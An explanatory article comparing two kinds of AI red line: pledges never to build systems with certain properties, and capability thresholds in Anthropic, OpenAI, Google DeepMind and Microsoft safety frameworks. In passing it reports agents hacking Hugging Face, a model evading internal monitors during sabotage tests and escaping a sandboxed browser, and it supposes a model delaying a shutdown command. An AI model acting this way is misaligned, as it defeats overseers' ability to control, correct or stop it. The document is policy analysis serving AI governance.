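# AI red lines: pledges never to build certain systems compared with thresholds triggered by measured capability

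## Two forms of red line for AI

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that a developer or a government says nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. The companies that train the most advanced AI models have drawn such limits in two forms. The first is a pledge never to build a certain kind of system, such as "we will not build a system that improves itself". The second is a promise to act when a model reaches a measured level of capability, such as "if tests show that a model can automate our research, we will add these safeguards or stop". Both examples concern the danger of AI that speeds up its own development, but a company that keeps the second promise may well still have such a system, with stronger security around it.

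The first form is a *design-refusal pledge*, a promise never to build AI systems with a specified property. The second is based on a *capability threshold*, a stated level of model ability at which a developer has promised to act. Developers publish their thresholds, and the measures tied to them, in a *frontier safety framework*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a *responsible scaling policy* (RSP), and people often refer to all such frameworks as RSPs.

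Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states the threshold form in one sentence, committing the company not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safety and security measures keep the risk acceptable. A pledge to refuse a design has no "unless" clause. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of demands that more than 900 people have signed, uses refusal wording in one demand, which says AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate", improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. One signatory, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman, had already written in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that the division was not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits".

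### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) defines frontier models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models, so the capability needed to qualify rises as the field advances.

Developers run *evaluations*, tests of what a model can do, to see whether the model has reached a threshold. The results depend partly on *elicitation*, the testers' effort to draw out the model's full ability. A model may fail a test it would have passed with better prompting or tools.

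*Safeguards* are measures against misuse or theft of a model, or loss of control over it. Some protect the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Others limit what users can get out of the model.

*Autonomy* means acting towards goals for long periods without human direction. In stronger senses, the system also sets its own goals. A pledge to limit autonomy is hard to interpret unless its author says which sense is meant.

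*Self-replication* is an AI system making a working copy of itself on other computers. The ability to do this comes in degrees, because a model might manage some of the necessary steps, such as acquiring money or computing power, and fail at others.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI improving AI, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. Writers differ on how much human involvement the term allows. Suleyman worries about a superintelligence that can "continuously improve itself". One way to reach the closest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

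### The parts of a commitment

Every commitment of either form has five parts, whether or not its author has written them down: a condition that a system must meet for the commitment to apply, a test for that condition, a consequence, a person or body that decides, and a way to change the commitment later.

Anthropic (2023) filled in all five when it published the first RSP. Take self-replication:

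- **Condition.** The model succeeds on 50% of a listed set of tasks that involve the basic abilities needed to gather resources and survive outside the lab.
- **Test.** Anthropic would run evaluations every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power.
- **Consequence.** If the required security was not ready, training would pause.
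- **Who decides.** A designated Responsible Scaling Officer would see that staff carried out the policy and would report each quarter to the board. If a model had already overshot the next level, a group including the chief executive would decide whether to delete it.
- **Means of change.** The board had to approve any amendment, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. Anthropic also said it could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were recklessly building more powerful AI.

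Anthropic stated in the same document that its goal was to make the use of these models safe, "not to prohibit development" of them.

The design clause in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* states only the condition. Elsewhere, the signatories ask lawmakers for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems and criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. A company that adopted the clause as its own pledge would still have to work out how to test whether a system meets the condition, who decides, and how the pledge can be changed. The consequence seems obvious, since the company would not build the system, but it is less clear what the company should do if it discovers that it has already built one.

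How a red line can be changed can matter as much as the condition that triggers it. Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The July 2026 version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it remains free to pause. The phrase "or stop" in the opening example therefore describes the 2023 RSP better than the current one.

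### Rules for models and rules for customers

Two other kinds of rule are often mistaken for design refusals. One is the *model-behaviour rule*, which governs what a finished model may do rather than what the company may build. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), for public consultation. According to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, the code bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code runs to 37 pages and is to guide model development from 2027. Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

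Suppose a company trains a model that could copy itself to another data centre, and trains it never to do so. If the training works, the company has kept a model-behaviour rule against self-replication but broken a pledge never to build a system capable of it. The rule and the pledge lead to different results exactly when a model has a dangerous ability and does not use it, which is often what frontier developers are aiming for.

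Limits on what customers may do with a model can also be mistaken for either form of red line. Microsoft, for example, requires every customer of its enterprise AI services to follow a code of conduct. A better-known case involves Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift the contract's restrictions on using its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign. Those restrictions are red lines in the everyday sense, and costly ones to hold, but they constrain the buyer, so Anthropic could keep building models well suited to surveillance without breaching them.

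These rules differ in whose action would breach them. A design refusal is breached when the developer builds the system, a model-behaviour rule when the model does something prohibited, and a customer limit when the customer does. Public discussion tends to conflate the three. The World Economic Forum (2025), for example, used "behavioural red lines" to cover both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

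### Where the two forms came from

Thresholds came first, in Anthropic's policy of September 2023. The company credited the general idea to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and to ARC Evals, a group that specialised in testing models for self-replication. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted a voluntary version of the idea at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, the parent of the division best known for refusing to build certain systems.

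Each company at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise applies only after the company itself has assessed the risk and what safeguards can achieve. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly. These voluntary frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

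Prohibitions developed separately, among scientists and campaigners. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading researchers from China, the West and elsewhere, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing in March 2024. The statement lists five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators. The first rules out any system that could copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists counted creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability as a form of copying, which brings recursive self-improvement within the ban. The ban doesn't cover a system that improves itself with both human approval and human help.

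The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers called these "do-not-cross" limits in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign endorses no particular list, leaving that to scientists and diplomats, but its examples include a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation.

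These texts differ in an important detail of wording. A ban on systems "designed to" do something depends on what the developer intended to build, whereas a ban on systems "able to" do it covers any system with that capability, even if the developer did not intend it.

| Source | Key words | What decides a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | a model that "can" do one of two dangerous things | ability |
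| IDAIS, 2024 | "able to" copy or improve itself; "take actions" to gain undue power | ability for most lines, behaviour for power seeking |
| UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024 | "severe risks" that would be "intolerable" | risk, after safeguards |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | "capable of replicating" | ability |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026 | "designed so that they can" | design |

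The self-replication clauses in the two founding texts for prohibitions would both ban an ability rather than a design, and a ban on an ability needs a test for it, just as a threshold does. IDAIS accepted this. It put the onus on developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines, whether by rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, and it repeated the demand later in 2024 in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The Global Call's organisers go further and treat company frameworks, including Anthropic's RSP, as an early attempt to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice. The two traditions are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, and they differ most in what follows once a system has the ability. IDAIS would not allow the system to exist without human control over its copying, whereas under a threshold policy the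 decision depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

Design wording is the outlier, and its weakness is that models can develop abilities that nobody planned. Anthropic warned in 2023 that models might become capable of spreading on their own as they grew, and become dangerous "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". A developer whose model gained this ability could still truthfully say that it had never designed such a system.

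### How to compare them

The comparison turns on three questions: which form is better defined, which is more enforceable, and which is harder to evade.

A commitment is well defined if two informed people, given the same facts about a system, would agree on whether it has crossed the line, ideally before anyone builds it. The Seoul signatories accepted part of this standard when they wrote that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Detailed wording does not guarantee that a commitment meets the standard. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, but it also reported that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A comparison of how well defined the two forms are has to count cases like this against thresholds,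 and count every property named but not explained against refusals.

A red line is enforceable only if someone other than the people who made the promise can learn of a breach without relying on the company's word, and can then stop the project or make the breach expensive. That could be a regulator, a court, a large customer or a board willing to overrule the chief executive. The risk of embarrassment helps but is not enough. For each form of red line, an assessment of enforceability should identify who holds this power and what they can do with it.

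A developer can evade a red line, going ahead while claiming to have kept its word, by narrowing a definition, testing without much effort, or amending the text. One form of red line is harder to evade than the other if it makes these moves more difficult or easier for the public to see. Anthropic issued nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026 and keeps a public log of changes, so outsiders could see that it had removed the pause commitment. A company that made its pledge in an essay or an interview can stop repeating it without leaving such a record.

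## What Microsoft AI says it will not build

Microsoft AI has set out its refusals across two essays by Mustafa Suleyman, a series of interviews and a draft code of conduct. The statements differ in both wording and kind. Some are refusals to build systems with certain designs. In others, Suleyman promises to halt work on a system that turns out to be dangerous, or Microsoft sets a condition for releasing a finished model. Most of the code of conduct consists of rules for how models should behave.

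### The statements in order

The earliest company commitment is a condition on release. In July 2023, Microsoft promised that independent experts would red-team any new, highly capable model it trained itself, attacking the model before release to find flaws and dangerous capabilities (Microsoft, 2023). The company also promised to share summarised results with "key stakeholders", but it did not name any result that would stop a release.

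Suleyman objected to self-improving AI before he joined Microsoft in March 2024. In September 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI, he told MIT Technology Review that nobody should let an AI rewrite its own code without oversight, and suggested that such work might need a licence. At the TED conference in April 2024, he named autonomy and recursive self-improvement as thresholds beyond which the risk to society rises, and guessed that the world had five to ten years before it would have to confront self-improvement. These were opinions about what everyone should do, and they did not commit Microsoft to anything.

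Microsoft had little to refuse to build in those years because its contract with OpenAI already restricted its work. Fortune (2025) reported that the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all tasks. The contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation". OpenAI had an interest in enforcing that cap. Microsoft's later pledges set no numerical limits, and no other company has an interest in enforcing them.

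The two companies renegotiated in 2025, and on 6 November Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. In the launch essay, he described the team's goal as AI that tends towards the "domain specific", and "not an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". This is a design refusal, in which he describes a kind of system and says the team is building something else.

Suleyman (2025) restated the refusal that month in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Project Syndicate, writing that the project was about "avoiding, at all costs, an unbounded entity with total autonomy". "At all costs" makes the promise sound stronger, but ruling out "total autonomy" excludes fewer systems than ruling out "high degrees of autonomy". A developer could build a system that works unsupervised for weeks and still truthfully say that its autonomy was not total.

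In December 2025 Suleyman made a different promise, that Microsoft would not continue with a system that could "run away from us". It can take effect only after work on the system has begun and somebody has noticed the danger, so it needs a test, just as a capability threshold does.

Microsoft AI published its draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026, after five or six months of work. Suleyman told Reuters that the discussion of AI safety had become urgent since July, when a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called the attack "a warning shot". The company invited public comments for six weeks, with a revised code due around the end of the year.

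Suleyman told Herrera (2026) that day, in *Microsoft AI chief*, that "we don't want to create something that we can't control". But in another interview the same day, published in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026), he said: "There's no flat stop here. We have to keep developing." The second remark is consistent with the December 2025 promise if the promise applies to single systems and the remark to the company's research as a whole. On that reading, Microsoft could abandon one model and start on its successor the same week.

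The shortest statement, dated 30 November 2026, is "if we can't align it we should not build it". This is conditional, although it reads like a design refusal, and it uses "should" where a pledge would use "will". Somebody has to judge whether people can align a system, which Suleyman describes in his first essay as making it care enough about humans not to harm them. Researchers mostly find that out by training a system and studying it. In the same essay, Suleyman wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to the problem of containing and aligning a superintelligence. Read strictly, the two statements together would forbid building one today, but a looser reading of the newer statement allows any project whose leaders are optimistic about alignment.

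| Date | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | outside experts will test highly capable models before release | condition on release |
| November 2025 | no "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" | design refusal |
| November 2025 | "avoiding, at all costs, an unbounded entity with total autonomy" | design refusal, narrower |
| December 2025 | will not continue with a system that could "run away from us" | promise to halt |
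| September 2026 | the code's rules on shutdown, reasoning and unfinished tasks | model-behaviour rule |
| September 2026 | the code's passages on the company's own aims | design refusal, in part |
| November 2026 | "if we can't align it we should not build it" | design refusal with a condition |

### Which parts of the code bind the company

Microsoft titled its consultation a "Code of Conduct for MAI Models", and most of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), as journalists reported it, concerns what those models may do. Besides the bans on resisting shutdown and hiding their reasoning that Bishop reported, the models must accept correction and communicate in ways people can understand. They must treat any violation of the code as a failure. They must also leave a task undone if it would require a violation, a rule meant to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.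 *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reasonably summed up the contents as "principles for model behaviour". Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would use the finished code to train its models, as developers do with behaviour rules.

A few passages concern the company itself, and Claims Journal reported the most important ones:

- Microsoft rejects the race to build an "all-purpose superintelligence that could evade these safeguards". This is a design refusal, although a developer could satisfy it by building an all-purpose superintelligence and arguing that the safeguards would hold.
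- Microsoft is building something useful and safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability". This sets a priority. It tells staff which way to lean when safety and capability conflict, but it rules out no particular system.
- Developers should not engineer models to escape human control or deceive users. This comes closest to a usable prohibition, because it names two properties. It also turns on what the engineers intended, so a model that picked up deception during training would not breach it.

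Microsoft also rejects legal personhood and welfare for AI models. This position concerns what models are owed and does not restrict what the company may build.

The behaviour rule on human language could become a good design refusal with little change. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, explained that human language matters for control because models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and people cannot communicate that way. A laboratory could therefore refuse to build any system whose parts exchange vectors where they could exchange words. Unlike the terms "unbounded" and "total autonomy", that rule would let an engineer check a plan before training began, without guessing how capable the system would be.

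### Refusing self-improvement while pursuing it

On the day of the November 2025 launch, Suleyman spoke to Axios about when and how to let AI systems learn on their own. He said performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), "and we are also pursuing RSI, and we should" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). Press accounts of the launch, however, reported that Microsoft's humanist systems would not be able to improve themselves.

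Suleyman's essays are more guarded than the press accounts. In the launch essay, he says continuous self-improvement is one reason superintelligence would be hard to contain, but he does not promise to avoid it. In Project Syndicate, he contrasts his project with "simply making a system that can endlessly improve and run away with itself". That wording does not rule out a system that improves for a limited time, under supervision and towards a goal that people chose.

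The statements are consistent if RSI refers to a method used in the laboratory and the refusal covers a system that runs the whole process alone. On this reading, Microsoft can have its models write training code, invent practice problems and grade other models' answers, as long as people decide what to train and when to stop. This also fits Suleyman's 2023 objection to an AI rewriting its code *without oversight*. It is the most plausible reading because it is consistent with nearly everything he wrote himself, and only the press accounts contradict it.

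The drawback of this reading is that it makes the refusal a matter of degree. People are plainly in charge when an engineer approves each change to a model, but it is much harder to say whether they are when an engineer signs off a weekly summary of thousands of experiments that agents designed and ran. Suleyman's statements do not set a point between these cases at which the refusal would begin to apply. A laboratory could move from the first case to the second over a year or two without anyone proposing to build a self-improving system.

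### How a refusal would work inside a laboratory

Suppose Microsoft AI has refused to build any system that improves itself without human direction, but wants an agent to improve the company's code for training models. The refusal would have an effect only if it changed what people do at four stages.

The first stage is the research brief, in which a team explains the project's purpose and asks for computing power. There is no model to test yet, so a reviewer has to judge from the plan whether the system could end up with the forbidden property. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject the plan or narrow it, for instance to an agent that proposes changes for engineers to approve. Microsoft has published aims for this stage, mainly in Suleyman's essays, and outlined a practice. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development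 (OECD), the company states that threat modelling, impact assessments and red-teaming inform both its planning and its deployment decisions. A reviewer would still need a definition of the forbidden property and a rule for doubtful cases.

Next, the team chooses a training objective, which determines what behaviour the training rewards. If it rewards only faster code, the training may produce an agent that removes whatever slows the work down, including the step where it waits for approval. A refusal would exclude such rewards, as well as any arrangement in which the agent sets its own tasks and updates its own weights before a person has agreed. The code of conduct applies at this stage, since Microsoft intends to train on it. But training on the code of conduct affects what the agent tends to do without removing its skill at improving AI systems, which is what the project in this example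 aims to develop.

Tools and permissions come third. A model that writes excellent training code becomes part of a self-improving system once staff give it computing power, access to model weights and permission to start training runs. If they withhold any of these, a person has to take part in each round. For a general coding model, this may be the only stage at which a refusal can work, because the skill that speeds up a customer's software also speeds up AI research. Microsoft AI already offers an agentic coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a revised internal standard with separate requirements for models, platforms and applications, along with safeguards suited to agents. The standard is a procedure for making agents safer, and a refusal would add a list of permissions that no agent receives,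 however good the safeguards are.

The last stage is product release. By then the system exists, so the company has already either kept its refusal or broken it. A release review may find a breach, but too late to prevent it, and the review may never cover an agent that the company uses only in-house. Microsoft has nevertheless published the most detail about this stage. In 2023 it promised outside testing, and it told the OECD that a central team of professional red-teamers examines its highest-risk systems before deployment. It also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which relies on capability thresholds. Its procedures are least detailed for the research brief, the stage at which a design refusal would be most useful.

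### The case for refusing in advance

Suleyman thinks nobody has worked out how to contain and align a superintelligence that keeps improving "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and he says every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. Developers who build such a system and rely on safeguards are betting that unfinished research will succeed in time. They can avoid that bet by leaving out the dangerous property. Suleyman claims this advantage for his own approach, which he says would serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research".

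Refusing in advance also spares the developer some difficult work. If the system never exists, nobody has to protect it from theft while executives decide what to do with it, forecast how much harm it could cause, or rely on an evaluation that may have underestimated its abilities. A company that turns down a project at the start has also spent very little, whereas one that stops after training has paid for the computing power, employs people who want to see their work released, and may have customers waiting.

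But a developer who refuses in advance must still predict which training methods, at which scale, will produce a system with the forbidden property, and current models often gain abilities that nobody planned. Suleyman's answer is to build narrower systems, which he expects to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". His best example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for medical diagnosis, which solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By his account, human doctors solve about 20% of them at most.

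The example supports him less well than it seems to. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that steers general-purpose language models through a diagnosis, so only its use is narrow. Suleyman also lists an AI companion for everybody that would help people learn, act and be productive, which doesn't seem domain-specific. If useful narrow products need broad models, refusing to build "unbounded" systems has to mean limiting what the broad models can do, and Microsoft would still have to measure capability.

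### What it costs

Suleyman told Albergotti that developers would have to give up some capability so that humans could stay in control. He called this "a very tough tradeoff" because humanity had never had to make one like it. The code of conduct accepts the same loss in its passage on generality, autonomy and capability.

The competitive disadvantage may be a bigger problem. In the launch essay, Suleyman concedes a collective action problem, since less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. If so, a company that refuses alone may give up the benefits of a dangerous system without preventing anyone else from building it. In 2025 he proposed that companies and governments coordinate. By September 2026 he was more specific, telling Herrera that coordination "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He also listed obstacles,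 including choosing a neutral third party and deciding what an evaluator placed inside a company would do. His proposal fits poorly with design refusals, because disclosing how capable a model is helps outsiders check a capability threshold but reveals little about what a company has declined to build.

Microsoft may have given up less than Suleyman's language suggests. Albergotti argued that the company's business customers are not asking for superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that was extremely reliable. If he is right, AI under firm human control is also the product that Microsoft is best placed to sell. The company has also had few chances to give anything up. Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that his team was "a good year or two" away from producing frontier models, and by September 2026 Microsoft was aiming to join the leading developers in 2027. Until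 Microsoft can build the kind of system it has refused to build, the fact that it hasn't built one is weak evidence that the pledge works.

### The same form as a demand on everyone

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, applies the same form of red line to the whole industry. Its "No Reckless Architectures" clause covers self-replication, autonomous self-improvement and resistance to shutdown, which are more specific properties than any in Suleyman's essays. The word "autonomous" also leaves room for the supervised self-improvement that he says Microsoft is pursuing. Because the signatories want the rule to apply to every developer, it would address his worry about less careful rivals if governments adopted and enforced it.

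Resistance to shutdown appears in both the clause, which is a refusal to design certain systems, and Microsoft's code, which sets rules for model behaviour. Suppose a Microsoft model delays a shutdown command during a test so that it can finish a task. The model has failed under the code, and one log file is enough to prove it. Whether Microsoft has broken the clause depends on whether it designed the model so that it could resist. The company would reply that it had trained the model to do the opposite, and the log file could not disprove this.

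## How a capability threshold works, from risk scenario to pause

For each danger, a developer that relies on capability thresholds picks a scenario, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon, and names the model ability that would make it possible. The developer sets a level of that ability as the threshold, tests its models during and after training, and decides whether any has reached the threshold. If one has, the developer applies safeguards matched to that level, or holds the model back if the safeguards are not ready.

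Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. On 22 May 2025 it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the ASL-3 threshold, although it had not established this.

### Choosing the danger and setting the level

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Measurability is the most important criterion when comparing thresholds with pledges never to build certain systems. Under this rule, a danger that nobody knows how to measure gets no threshold, however severe it might be, but a company can still refuse to build a system that might pose it.

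For Opus 4, the scenario was that many people would use the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get this help through a *universal jailbreak*, a prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than by stealing the model. The company gives this reasoning in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

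The developer then asks what stops people from carrying out the scenario today. Microsoft calls these obstacles technical bottlenecks in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and uses them to rule out some scenarios early. Know-how is one obstacle for CBRN weapons, so Anthropic set the ASL-3 threshold at a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

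Because the ability comes in degrees, the developer also has to choose a level. The current RSP sets two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and the lower one is close to the 2025 wording. A model reaches the higher level when a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds) to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. Microsoft grades most dangers as low, medium, high or critical. A model counts as medium if it gives an expert some help with a known CBRN weapon, and high if it gives a science graduate "meaningful uplift" with the same weapon.

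### Testing with a margin

A model can become dangerous before its training ends, since employees may already be using it and a thief could copy it. It can also become more capable after release, as the developer adds tools or trains it further. Microsoft therefore tests its most advanced models during pretraining (the first stage of training), when pretraining ends, after the later stages, and before deployment. It repeats the tests at least every six months.

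Screening tests measure general skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model that does well on them gets a deeper assessment of the dangerous abilities themselves. Testers may fine-tune the model, connect it to tools or have several copies work together, and Microsoft asks them to put in as much effort as a realistic attacker could.

Because testing happens at intervals, a model might cross the threshold between two tests. Anthropic's 2023 RSP addressed this with a safety margin. It required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with tests designed to give warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous capability. A model that triggered no warning was therefore more than a sixfold increase away. Its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test, which would leave a margin of at least a factor of 1.5.

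The calculation works only if testers can predict how abilities grow with effective compute. Anthropic conceded after a year that its techniques could not predict this confidently. In October 2024 it replaced the factor of six with informal estimates and lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

Google DeepMind gets part of its safety margin from a second, lower set of thresholds, called *tracked capability levels*, which it introduced in some areas in April 2026. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches one of these levels triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before it reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safety and security measures as a standard part of development, without waiting for a model to reach a critical threshold.

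By the time of Opus 4, Anthropic's staff had to show that a new model was far enough below the threshold. In one test, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, a safety document that Anthropic published with the model, those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The company did not treat its results as proof that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer argue with confidence that the model was safely below it.

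### Deciding under doubt

That was enough to bring in ASL-3 under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect eight days before the launch. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without ASL-3.

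OpenAI treated doubt in much the same way in August 2026. After testing Astra, an unreleased model, it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tightened its security and continued testing. By 1 September it was sure that Astra had reached that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a well-defended web browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-defended operating system, using flaws it had found itself.

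Acting on doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold is easier for a company whose safeguards are nearly ready. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. A company with nothing prepared has a motive to find that its model is still below the threshold, and it usually makes that assessment itself.

Outsiders can disagree with the judgement, as the evaluation group METR, formerly ARC Evals, did over Anthropic's thresholds for AI research. METR, which had access to unpublished company data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR could publish this view, but under the RSP the decision remains with Anthropic.

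### Applying the safeguards, or waiting

ASL-3 has a deployment half, which limits what users can get out of a model, and a security half, which protects the weights. Anthropic planned four layers for deployment:

- Access controls would let vetted users, such as safety testers, work with adjusted safeguards.
- Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot harmful material, would check each request and each answer in real time.
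- Slower monitoring would follow. A cheap model might scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff would respond rapidly to new jailbreaks, for example by retraining the classifiers.

The plans required more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and included fake weights as bait for intruders.

These safeguards don't remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so someone who got past the classifiers could still use it. This is one reason the current RSP also commits Anthropic to bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways past the safeguards. A threshold policy allows a model to have the dangerous ability and relies on safeguards to prevent its misuse.

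If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to wait. The launch of Opus 4 didn't test Anthropic's promise to pause, because the company released the model and its safeguards together. The case is good evidence that a threshold can get a company to deploy expensive safeguards while it is still unsure whether the model has crossed that threshold, but it is almost no evidence of whether Anthropic would have paused.

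Astra comes closer to a test. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements, and it delayed parts of development and release for several weeks. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether the safeguards were good enough despite this weakness.

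Companies also stop for reasons outside the threshold procedure. OpenAI halted some of its frontier training for two weeks after an incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Neither halt shows whether a company would keep a promise to pause when it would prefer to carry on, which is when such a promise matters most.

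### The four frameworks now in force

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its RSP as current. OpenAI works from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It published a second document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) called the older text "the foundation" of its approach. The latest version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, from April 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, this version requires an internal governance body to approve a *safety case*, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, before a model goes into broad use. Microsoft last revised its framework in February 2026.

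| Company | Risks covered | Who decides | What a crossing triggers | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on risks from rivals | ASL-3 protections or better for weapons; monitoring, security projects and outside review for automated research | promised in two scenarios, possible in others |
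| OpenAI, April 2025 | biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | at High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | promised at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | internal governance body | assessment, stronger security and a safety case | possible |
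| Microsoft, February 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; manipulation | executive officers or their delegates | further review, security and mitigation until the model rates low or medium | promised if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk |

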